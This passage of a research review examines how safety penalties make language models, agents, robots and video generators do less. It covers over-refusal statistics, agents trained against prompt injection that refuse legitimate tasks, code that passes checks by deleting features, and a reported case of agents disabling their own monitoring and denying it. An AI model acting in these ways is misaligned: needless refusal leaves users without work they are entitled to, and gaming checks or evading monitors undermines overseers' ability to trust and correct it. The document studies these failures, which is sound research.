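| Trigger-matched examples (Xue and colleagues) | Llama 3, uncensored | 43% → 79% (Koala) | 99% → 92% |

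Lu and colleagues add a contrastive stage before safety training. Using harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, they train the model's middle layer to produce similar activations within each group and different activations between the groups. This should reduce K between the groups, so that later training on refusals spreads less from one to the other. The method also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 45% to 39%.

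Chen, Hao and colleagues retested the method against ordinary fine-tuning on three models. It did better for all three on the hard subset of OR-Bench but worse for two of them on XSTest, and it was less safe in every case. Their ordinary fine-tuning was a harder baseline to beat because it already included 100 lookalike prompts with helpful answers.

Those 100 examples made a large difference by themselves. Before any further training, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered only 26% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, including the lookalikes, raised this to 66%. The method that Chen, Hao and colleagues propose then raised it to 77%. For each lookalike prompt, it replaces the gradient g with

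g − Pg,

where Pg is the part of g that lies in the main directions of the harmful examples' gradients. It also adds a contrastive loss. The same examples don't help every model, however. With Gemma-7B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered compliance on these prompts from 62% to 58%, and the full method raised it to 70%.

Xue and colleagues instead trained models to answer harmless prompts built from the refusal triggers. Training on 248 of these examples worked far better than training on about 22,000 ordinary ones, reducing refusals of Koala's general user questions from 57% to 21%. With looser rewordings of the triggers, refusals stayed between 55% and 60%. This is good evidence that the harmless examples' similarity to the harmful ones matters more than their number.

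Safety also fell more, with the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, rising from 1.4% to 8.0%. Xue and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the increase may come from harmless replies.

### Competing rewards

Models that reason before they answer could in principle work out what an ambiguous request means. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that the reasoning in several open models often just justified a decision to refuse. When the reasoning became harmful, the final answer usually did too.

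Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two opposing rewards on harmful prompts. One reward increased with the harmfulness of the model's reasoning, up to a cap, and the other increased with the safety of its final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness. They wanted the model to consider a harmful reading of a request without letting that reading decide the answer.

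Adding the two rewards together for the whole output didn't work well. The answers quickly became safe, training then kept making the reasoning more harmful, and helpfulness on harmless prompts fell. Kim and Kumar therefore applied each reward only to its own part of the output and calculated separate GRPO advantages for the reasoning and the answer.

They combined the rate of successful defence against attacks, s, with the compliance rate on harmless prompts, c, as

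√((s² + c²)/2).

The new model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained only on the safety of its final answers. But this formula penalizes unbalanced models only lightly. A model that refused everything would have s = 1 and c = 0 but still score 0.71, so the two rates are more informative separately. The method also deliberately produces harmful reasoning, which is a risk if users can read it.

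### Safe completions

OpenAI introduced a different approach, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. In safe-completion training, the reward is based on the answer instead, and the model is rewarded for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules.

This matters most for dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes. Someone who asks how a toxin affects the body may be a student or a poisoner, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish them. A general explanation of symptoms and treatment may be safe for either, so the model can answer without determining the user's intent. OpenAI reported that the change made its models both safer and more helpful on such requests.

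This kind of reward removes the main advantage of refusal, because a bare refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness. The reward also depends on a grader that can recognise dangerous detail in a partly helpful answer. If the grader misses some dangerous detail, the model has an incentive to include it.

### How much caution is right

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that being unhelpful has real downsides and is never automatically safe. A needless refusal can leave a patient without medical information or a programmer without a fix, and these harms add up over many users. The constitution says Claude should still decline some high-risk tasks even if only one requester in a million could use them to harm others, but that it can help with low-risk tasks even if most requesters have bad intentions.

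The reasoning behind both positions fits in one inequality. Suppose a share p of the people who send a given request would misuse the answer. If helping one of them does harm h, and helping anyone else does good b, refusing is better when

p · h > (1 − p) · b.

If one in a thousand requesters would misuse an answer, refusing is justified only if the harm from that misuse is at least 999 times the benefit to each legitimate user. Such a ratio is plausible for instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not for most questions about household chemicals. Only the harm added by the answer counts, so it is lower when the information is freely available.

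The same calculation applies to a change in training. Xue and colleagues' trigger-matched examples led the model to answer 36 more of every 100 harmless questions and about 7 more of every 100 harmful requests. If 1% of all requests are harmful, the change is worthwhile as long as the harm from answering a harmful request is less than about 540 times the benefit of answering a harmless one. A developer might accept that tradeoff for insults but not for weapons, which is a reason to set caution separately for each topic.

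In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic treated evasiveness as a problem in *Constitutional AI*, but acknowledged that it could be a virtue in some contexts. In their earlier assistant project, they suggested penalising bad behaviour more strongly to improve a model's worst replies. A stronger penalty makes sense where a single bad answer could do great harm, but applying it to every topic would also produce, once again, an assistant that recommends therapy to anyone who is displeased.

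## Agents and coding models that act less

### Robots that learn to stand still

The problem is easy to see in walking robots, because their null output is standing still. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a controller for the A1, a four-legged robot. The reward rises with forward speed, up to 0.35 metres per second, and falls with nine kinds of unwanted movement, including wasted work, hard footfalls, jerky changes in torque and slipping feet. The robot learned to stay in place when the full penalties applied from the start of training.

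This reward includes forward speed as well as penalties for defects. Speed has a weight of 20, so walking at the speed limit earns 7 points per time step before penalties, while standing still earns about zero. But early in training, the robot can't yet walk. Suppose a clumsy attempt earns 1 point for moving forward and loses 3 in penalties. Its total of −2 is worse than standing still, so training discourages such attempts, and the robot never develops the skilled gait that might earn 7 points and lose only 2.

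Kumar and colleagues therefore started with very small penalties and raised them on a fixed schedule. If the penalties begin at 3% of full strength, the clumsy attempt scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and moving beats standing. They took the strategy from Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, who trained a larger robot called ANYmal. In that work, a factor k multiplies the penalties but not the terms that define the task, and each update changes it to

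k_new = k^d,

where k and d both start between 0 and 1 and d stays fixed. Raising a number below 1 to a power below 1 makes it larger, so k climbs towards 1. If k starts at 0.3 and d is 0.997, k reaches about 0.77 after 500 updates and 0.94 after 1,000.

By the time the penalties reach full strength, the robot can walk, and it would lose the forward reward if it stopped. The penalties still work. ANYmal beat its previous speed record by 25%, and when tested on following speed commands, it used an average of 78 watts of mechanical power, compared with 97 for the best earlier controller.

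Raising the penalties slowly works because walking scores higher than standing still under the final reward, and the only difficulty is finding it. If standing still scored highest, the agent would still stop walking, only later.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a version of the controller without the part that adapts to new conditions. With more than 8 kilograms on its back, the robot rarely fell but also didn't move forward, so counting only falls would have made the test look like a success.

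### Comparing each action with doing nothing

An agent that has to fetch a box may knock over a vase on the way if its reward doesn't depend on the vase. Since designers can't list every such accident in advance, some researchers have tried to penalise side effects in general. That requires a baseline state of the world to measure change against.

The starting state is an obvious choice, but it also charges the agent for changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to interfere with them. Comparing each action with doing nothing avoids this. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, define the penalty for action a in state s as

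penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ is doing nothing and Q_i is how well the agent could pursue an auxiliary goal i afterwards. The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times this penalty, after scaling.

If a is ∅, the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero. The formula takes the absolute value, so it penalizes every action that changes what the agent could do later, even if the change is an improvement. With a high enough λ, no task's reward exceeds its penalty, and the best policy is to do nothing. A schedule like the robots' can't help, because inaction really does have the highest score. The designer has to lower λ or make the penalty more selective.

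The starting point of the comparison also matters. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, and the vase therefore broke, the agent can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing one step at a time, as the formula above does, removes this incentive.

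However, doing nothing can also cause harm, and measuring harm against a baseline of inaction leaves that harm out. A driver who lets go of the wheel will probably crash, and a software agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

### Ordinary work after defence training

Language-model agents are seldom trained with an explicit penalty of this kind, but they can learn from their training examples that doing nothing is the safe default. Much of the evidence comes from defences against prompt injection, an attack using hidden instructions that AgentDojo tests.

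Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, ran defended and undefended models on 97 AgentDojo tasks, with a limit of ten steps each. One defence, StruQ, uses supervised fine-tuning and special delimiters to separate instructions from data. SecAlign uses DPO on pairs in which the preferred response doesn't carry out the hidden instruction. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version, built on Llama 3.1.

| Model | Valid first action | Refusal at first step | Malformed first action | Tasks completed |
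|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.9% | 0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B with StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B with SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 1.0% |

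The SecAlign models refused nearly half of the tasks at the first step, before they had read any outside material. The Llama version, when asked to find a quarterly report in a documents folder, replied that it couldn't interact with file systems, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so. It repeated this reply until it ran out of steps.

StruQ mostly caused malformed commands, which is more a loss of skill than a tendency to act less. Many of these errors were recoverable, since Llama-3 with StruQ completed 80% of the tasks despite getting the first step right only 23% of the time.

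With SecAlign, more than half of Mistral's runs began with a valid action but almost none finished, so first-step refusals can't explain its collapse. In one example, the agent checked a bank balance as requested and then declined nine times in a row to make the transfer. Li and Zhao also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs, so some of the later failures were probably reactions to those phrases.

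The completion rates may be too high. For every model, completed tasks and timeouts add up to exactly 100%, so no run was counted as finishing with a wrong result. That would be surprising for models of this size, so the score may mostly measure whether the agent declared the task finished.

On a separate set of prompts, the SecAlign version of Llama-3 refused 25% of harmless technical texts, up from zero, but only 27% of disguised harmful requests, down from 83%, so the training had not made the model more cautious in general. The harmful requests used tricks such as encoded text and false pretexts, so they don't measure how well SecAlign resists the hidden instructions it was designed for. Meta SecAlign's completion rate was only one point below the undefended Llama-3's, which suggests that large losses are avoidable, although the two models come from different Llama versions.

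### Why later text looks suspicious

An experiment without tools helps explain why an agent might start a task and then stall. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3 defended with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the undefended model refused 4% of the second. Mistral defended with SecAlign refused 1% of the first questions and 90% of the second.

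Attacks in the training data usually come near the end of the prompt, so a model can do well in training by discounting whatever comes last. For an agent, that is the latest tool output, which contains the information needed for the next step. The training was meant to stop models from obeying a late instruction that departs from the original task. The model did something similar when it skipped the second of two questions, even though both came from the user.

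Li, Yu and colleagues also found that inserting a single term common in attacks raised needless refusals by up to 50%, while comparable technical terms did not. StruQ shortened Llama-3's answers to exam questions, so some of the lost accuracy may come from less reasoning rather than open refusal.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests from users can reduce its performance just as much. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B for one pass over AgentAlign, a dataset of 18,749 examples that mixes refusals of harmful requests with ordinary tool use. The share of threats the model handled safely rose from 44% to 91% on their own benchmark. But its accuracy fell from 64% to 17% on BFCL Multi-Turn, which checks the final state after a series of tool calls, and from 86% to 65% on API-Bank, a set of simpler tool-use tasks.

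AgentAlign had reported little loss of usefulness on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent requests. Sun and colleagues instead used tasks that require an exact sequence of correct calls, and reported that the fine-tuned model largely stopped calling tools. Some of the drop could still reflect lost skill, since fine-tuning on new examples can overwrite old abilities. Fine-tuning the same model on only the ordinary tool-use examples would show how much the refusal examples contributed.

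### Showing agents how to continue safely

The content of the safety examples makes a large difference. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to operate a desktop computer from screenshots. They had 2,199 examples of ordinary tasks and 81 refusals, for requests that were harmful or had no safe solution. In another 460 examples, the agent met a hazard such as a fake website, avoided it and completed the task anyway. They then compared different mixtures over the same number of training steps:

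| Training examples | Ordinary tasks completed (OSWorld) | Harmful outcomes avoided (OS-BLIND) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe continuations | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The refusals make up only 3% of the full dataset but account for most of the gain in avoidance. Replacing the safe continuations with more refusals lowered task completion by 6.5 points and did not meaningfully improve avoidance. If refusals are the only responses to danger in its training data, an agent has no example of working around a suspicious pop-up and continuing the task.

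An agent gets the same avoidance score on OS-BLIND whether it finishes the task safely, refuses or fails, a limitation that Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The 13% for safe continuations may therefore understate their value, because the score doesn't count the completed work that distinguishes them from refusals.

Other methods have improved safety and task success at once. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that turns an agent's failures into corrected examples and filters them for security, usefulness and needless refusals. It reports that on AgentDojo's email tasks, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 56% while task success rose from 12% to 38%. The other four categories followed the same pattern. The original agent completed so few tasks that it had plenty of room to improve, so the result doesn't show that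 a highly capable agent would gain as well.

Correcting an agent's plan also seems to work better than blocking its actions. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), training an add-on to correct agents' decisions improved results for all four models tested, both on harmless tasks that look suspicious and on harmful tasks that look routine. GuardAgent instead decides whether to allow each tool call. Compared with the untrained add-on, it made agents safer on the harmful tasks but less useful on the harmless ones.

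*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that its aligned agents outperformed unaligned ones on a set of legitimate tasks. This evidence is weaker because the same project built the test, and its agents learned to request approval before sensitive actions such as deleting a directory. A test that counts such requests as correct would score these agents higher than agents that proceed without asking.

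### Refusal learned from the conversation

An agent can become less active without any change to its weights. Sun and colleagues began a conversation with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the agent legitimate tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of these tasks with an empty history, 9.2% after five refusal examples and 14.8% after twenty. Qwen3-30B's refusal rate reached only 0.8%, while the smaller Gemma 4 model's rose from 15.7% to 20.8%.

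The study's main finding, however, was that agents were least safe at the start of a conversation and became safer after completing ordinary tasks. Sun and colleagues call this the cold-start safety gap. Llama-3.1-8B handled 6% of threats safely with no earlier tasks and 58% after twenty. Its API-Bank accuracy also rose, from 80% to 87%, so the extra safety didn't come from a general reluctance to use tools.

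In a variation on this experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the twenty ordinary requests but replaced the agent's work with a stock reply such as "Sure, I can help." Safety rose to 92%, well above the level after real work, but API-Bank accuracy fell from 79% to 50%. The model had apparently learned to answer without calling any tools. This may account for some of its safety, although the judge also counted a stated intention to cause harm as unsafe.

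Instructions can have similar effects. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) found that unsupported warnings in an agent's inputs can make it abstain needlessly. Even on tasks without such warnings, an instruction to put caution first lowered GPT-5.4's completion rate from 88% to 71% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 98% to 90%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 96%. Developers who see an agent hold back should therefore test it with a neutral prompt and an empty history before blaming its training.

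### Omission bias

People often judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

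In later experiments, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. This can look like omission bias, since "no" means inaction when the question is "Should I intervene?" Asking the reverse question separates the two biases, and they found both. Suppose a model chooses inaction 80% of the time when "no" means inaction and 40% when "no" means action. Its average of 60% indicates a modest preference for inaction, and the gap between the two wordings comes from a preference for "no".

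They then compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably come from chatbot fine-tuning. The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't identify which part of fine-tuning is responsible. Chatbot fine-tuning usually combines imitation of written answers, preference training and safety training, any of which could teach a model to advise against acting. A base model may also give unstable answers because it hasn't learned to respond to questions, so a nearly even split in its answers could hide a bias it already had.

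Researchers could test this better by saving a copy of the model after each stage of training and giving every copy the same dilemmas in both wordings. If penalties for harm are responsible, the preference for inaction should jump after safety training and grow with the share of refusals in that training. Researchers would also need to check the effect on the model's behaviour, because advising a fictional person not to intervene is different from leaving an assigned task unfinished.

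### Code that is safer because it does less

In code, the null output is a program that runs but doesn't do its job. Such a program can avoid a security flaw by leaving out the feature that would contain it. For example, a website that rejects every uploaded file has no vulnerability in how it stores uploads, and an empty function contains nothing for a security scanner to flag.

Automatic repair tools had this problem long before language models wrote much code. GenProg and similar systems tried many changes to a faulty program and accepted any that passed its tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that most of the reported patches were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality. To show how little the tests checked, they built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality.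 Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of 105 benchmark defects, and GenProg found them for 18. Kali fixed three defects correctly, and GenProg fixed two.

Deletion was the right repair for those three defects, but for the other 24, the program passed the tests even though it was still wrong.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) found the same problem with language models in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. Earlier evaluations had often measured security on one set of programs and functionality on another. When they checked both on the same code, four methods for making models write secure code often made the code more secure but less functional. Many of them more than halved the original model's combined performance on security and functionality. Some of the code left out the vulnerable lines, and some was unrelated to the task.

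Separate scores can hide this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 work, and 30 of those are secure. Another 20 are broken but have no detectable flaw, so 50 programs pass a security scanner. After fine-tuning, only 30 programs work, 24 of them securely, and 60 of the broken ones pass the scanner. The security score has risen from 50% to 84%, but the number of programs that are both working and secure has fallen from 30 to 24. The model has still learned something useful, since the share of its working programs that are secure has risen from 50% to 80%.

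For this reason, recent benchmarks test both whether code works and whether it is secure. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has models write the server side of web applications, then runs functional tests and real attacks on them. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, produced working code for about 60% of the 392 tasks, and attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs that each model wrote. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents 200 requests for new features in existing software. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet delivered working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure.

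These figures come from old models and don't describe current ones. But they show that training for function alone leaves a lot of insecure code, so dropping the security penalty isn't a solution to lost function.

### Agents that don't stop

Rewarding only completion creates the opposite incentive to a defect-only reward. An agent gains nothing by giving up, just as a model gains nothing by abstaining when its factual answers are graded only right or wrong, so it has an incentive to get around any safeguard that blocks the task. Kang and colleagues saw a mild version of this when further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised their agent's completion rate from 49.7% to 54.2% but lowered its avoidance of harmful outcomes from 66.3% to 64.3%.

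In October 2026, OpenAI described two more serious cases, which ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring". The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Training agents to complete tasks is therefore only a possible cause.

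Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, requires the company's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how it affects either kind of error.

A reward that matches Microsoft's order must score three outcomes differently. Kang and colleagues multiply task completion by safety, so an agent gets full credit only if it finishes without triggering a hazard. But giving up and finishing unsafely both score zero, so the agent has no reason to choose failure over a violation. A reward could instead give 1 for finishing within the rules, 0 for failing and −k for breaking a rule. This has the same form as the reward for factual answers in which an error scores −k, so the agent should continue only if its chance of breaking a rule is below 1/(1 + k). With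 k = 99, a 1% chance of a violation is enough to stop it, and an agent that can't estimate such small risks accurately will abandon a lot of harmless work.

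## Bonuses, constraints and the cost of rewarding activity too much

Developers can stop a defect penalty from favouring inactivity by including activity in the objective. They can reward activity directly, require a minimum level of it, multiply it by quality, or maximise usefulness under a limit on defects.

An invented example shows how these options differ. The prompt asks for a juggler. The still clip has an activity of 0.1 and no defects. The moving clip has an activity of 1 and one defect, a hand with six fingers. Let a be activity, D the number of defects and c the penalty for each defect.

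| Objective | Formula | When the moving clip wins |
|---|---|---|
| Additive bonus | b·a − c·D | b > 1.11c |
| Minimum level m, with a charge s for falling short | −c·D − s·max(0, m − a) | s > 2.5c, if m = 0.5 |
| Product of quality and activity | e^(−cD) · a^w | w > 0.43c |
| Usefulness u under a defect limit d | maximise average u subject to average D ≤ d | In a share d of outputs |

In the last row, suppose that usefulness equals activity for this prompt. If the limit is 0.3 defects per clip, the best the model can do is produce the moving clip 30% of the time. To find such a solution, training usually maximises u − λD, where the Lagrange multiplier λ is a weight on defects that the algorithm adjusts until the average number of defects meets the limit. The two clips score equally at λ = 0.9. Below that value, the model scores highest by always producing the moving clip, and above it by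 always producing the still one. A KL penalty lets the model settle on a mixture. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out producing both clips equally often, a λ of about 0.985 gives 30% moving clips.

A third clip, with violent camera shake, has an activity of 3 and two defects. Under the additive bonus, the still clip wins if b is below 0.69c and the shaking clip wins if b is above it, so no bonus makes the ordinary moving clip the best of the three. Under the product, the moving clip wins only if w is between 0.43c and 0.91c. The defect limit does no better if u is raw activity, because the shaking clip adds more activity per defect. With a minimum level, the shaking clip never beats the moving one, because motion above the minimum adds nothing to the score. The same is true of the defect limit if u stops rising at the amount of motion the prompt needs.

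This assumes that shaking counts as a defect. Otherwise, a gently shaking clip with no recorded defects could meet the motion minimum and win, so a reward model needs examples of fake motion among the losing clips in its training data.

### A limit on harm instead of a fixed penalty

The constrained form came to chatbots with the work of Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. Their crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One model learned a helpfulness reward R from these labels. Another learned a cost C, which is positive for unsafe replies and negative for safe ones. Training then looks for

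min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of the average of R − λ(C − limit).

λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit, giving harm more weight, and falls when the cost is below it. A refusal has a low cost but is also unhelpful, so a model that already meets the limit gains nothing by refusing more. Human evaluators judged that three rounds of this training made Alpaca-7B, a small open model, both more helpful and less harmful. The training also balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting did.

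Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to meet the limit, but they constrained the average instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter condition. With an average, a model could offset a harmful answer with very cautious replies elsewhere. For example, nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the average condition with one that must hold with high probability. This gives better assurance that the model meets the limit, but a model that has to leave a safety margin may refuse more often.

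Other successors change how training handles the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, divides the combined objective by 1 + λ:

(R − λC)/(1 + λ).

This keeps a large λ from causing very large updates, but the constraint can still temporarily act much like a defect-only reward. At λ = 9, helpfulness has a weight of 10% and harm 90%, so a model that starts far above the harm limit may learn to refuse before λ comes down. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier so that helpfulness always keeps some weight, but training may never reach the limit if that requires a multiplier above the cap.

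*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the multiplier but builds on DPO, partly because Safe RLHF needs a lot of memory and computation to train a reward model, a cost model and the chatbot.

### LongCat-Video's three rewards

Developers of video generators have mostly added rewards together. The best-described case is in the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), which covers a 13.6-billion-parameter generator from the Chinese technology company Meituan. When Meituan optimised an image-quality reward alone, the model drifted towards static video. Adding a motion reward counteracted this while keeping the better image quality.

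Meituan scored image quality in two ways using HPSv3, a model of human preferences for still images. The first score rates every frame against the general prompt "A high-quality image" and averages the results. The second compares frames with the video's own caption and uses only the best-scoring 30%, because averaging every frame could penalise a clip whose content changes over time.

Meituan built two further rewards by retraining versions of VideoReward, which it calls VideoAlign, on its own annotations. One scores how well the video matches the text. The other scores motion and is trained and run only on grayscale video, because the colour version was biased toward particular colours. The grayscale version's error on held-out data also started to rise later in training, a sign of less overfitting.

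Meituan trained the generator with GRPO on groups of four clips per prompt and normalised each reward separately before adding them:

A_k = (R_k − mean of R_k in the group)/σ_max,k, and A = Σ w_k A_k,

where σ_max,k is the largest standard deviation of reward k in any group in the batch. If the raw scores were added first, a reward that varies by several points could drown out one that varies by a tenth of a point. Using the largest standard deviation also limits noise. Suppose four clips have motion scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51. Ordinary GRPO would turn these tiny differences into advantages of −1 and +1. If another group has a standard deviation of 0.1, Meituan's version gives −0.05 and +0.05.

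The report illustrates the static tendency only with example clips, so the size of the effect is unclear. In a comparison of finished models, people preferred LongCat-Video to the open model Wan2.2 for motion quality on text prompts. When animating a still image, LongCat-Video scored highest of four models for visual quality, at 3.27 out of 5, but its motion quality score of 3.59 was below the top score of 3.80. The reward training used only text prompts.

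### Shortcuts that survive a mixture

A similar mixture failed badly in another project. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, fine-tuned the small version of Wan2.1 by weighting its ordinary training loss with each clip's reward. They tried three mixtures:

| Rewards | Dynamic degree | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 | 76.0 |
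| VideoReward's text alignment, motion quality and visual quality | 2.8 | 71.0 |
| The same, with HPSv3 in place of visual quality | 5.6 | 80.4 |
| The same as the row above, plus motion tracking | 75.0 | 84.1 |

The second mixture raised the VBench total by more than four points but removed nearly all motion. It included a motion-quality reward, but VideoReward had given frozen copies higher motion scores in the motion-ladder test, so the loss of motion isn't surprising. Meituan had retrained its motion judge, normalised the rewards separately and used a KL penalty, whereas Choi and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main runs. Any of these differences could explain why only Meituan's mixture preserved motion.

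The motion-tracking reward measures the fastest 5% of pixels in eight pairs of neighbouring frames and averages

min(m/τ, 1),

where m is their mean optical flow and τ is the threshold that VBench uses for dynamic degree. It is therefore a minimum level with no payment for extra motion. But it is also almost the same quantity as the test, so the rise to 75.0 mostly shows that the generator learned what it was trained on. Other scores give more independent evidence. Subject consistency rose from 91.8 to 98.3 and smoothness stayed at 98.4 or higher, which suggests that the new motion wasn't chaotic. The score for absence of flicker fell from 98.9 to 97.3, so some of it may have been flicker.

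For the image-to-video model SkyReels, Choi and colleagues changed the reward to subtract the median flow of the whole frame. They gave no reward when the remaining motion was below 3 pixels, full reward at 5 and none above 8. A camera pan that moves every pixel by 12 scores zero, since 12 − 12 = 0. A subject whose fastest parts move by 12 against a background moving by 7 gets the full reward. Dynamic degree rose from 64.6 to 72.4. Two other training algorithms that used the same reward mixture lowered it to 47.6 and 51.2, so even a well-designed activity term doesn't guarantee an increase.

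*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite failure. If training optimises motion too early or too strongly, the generator may learn to produce flicker or unstable camera shake, which raise the motion score but make the video look worse. Rewards can also conflict. For example, improving text alignment can reduce motion.

A different problem appears later in training, when all the clips for a prompt start to get nearly the same score and GRPO amplifies differences that may be mostly noise. The paper's method, TaRoS, reduces the weight of rewards that no longer separate the clips. For each reward it computes

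g = h(mean score − threshold) + β(S − S_next), with weights proportional to e^g,

where h is a rising function such as a sigmoid. S measures how unevenly the scores are spread within the group, from 0 if they are all equal to 1 if only one is above zero, and S_next is the same measure for the next reward in a fixed order. The first term works partly against the purpose, because it gives a reward more weight as its average rises. A saturated reward loses weight only if its loss of spread matters more.

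With three rewards, DanceGRPO, an earlier method that uses fixed weights, improved motion quality and text alignment but lowered visual quality from 3.45 to 3.41. TaRoS improved all three, raising visual quality to 3.50. People also preferred TaRoS's motion in 48% of judgements and the original model's in 19%. But Choi and colleagues cite a dynamic degree of 57.7 for TaRoS and 58.3 for DanceGRPO, so the better scores didn't come with more movement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

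Rewarding activity can also have unwanted effects in text models and agents, as it does with camera shake in video. A bonus for detail led to irrelevant facts about immigration law, and further training on task completion made a desktop agent slightly worse at avoiding harm. Rewarding a chatbot for the amount of help it gives, whatever the request, would also reward it for complying with dangerous requests.

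### Limiting or undoing the loss

A KL penalty limits how far any reward can move the model. For video generators, *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) calculates it as

Σ_t ω_t ‖v_new(x_t, t) − v_original(x_t, t)‖²,

where v is the direction in which each model would change the noisy clip x_t at step t, and ω_t is a weight. The penalty treats all changes alike, so it resists the removal of defects as well as the removal of motion.

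Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *KVPO*, tested several strengths on LongLive, a generator that builds long videos block by block:

| KL weight | Visual quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.86 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 6.92 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 10.04 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 10.21 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 9.68 | 1.84 |

Without the penalty, the model ended up worse even on the rewards it was trained to raise. A weight of 20 reduced the improvement. However, the motion scores come from VideoReward, so they don't show whether the clips moved more or less. In image generation, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that a KL penalty with adaptive strength led to fewer plain white backgrounds while reward scores stayed high. Such backgrounds are a low-activity shortcut for a still picture.

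Early stopping works only if there is a good point to stop. In *Diffusion-DRF*, training on VideoReward helped at first, but training on PickScore, another preference model, soon made the videos much worse than the original model's. Su and colleagues also found that results varied unpredictably between checkpoints when the reward model stayed fixed, which makes a single good checkpoint less trustworthy.

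Merging moves a finished model part of the way back. If W₀ is the original model's weights and ΔW the change from fine-tuning, the merged model uses

W₀ + αΔW, with α between 0 and 1.

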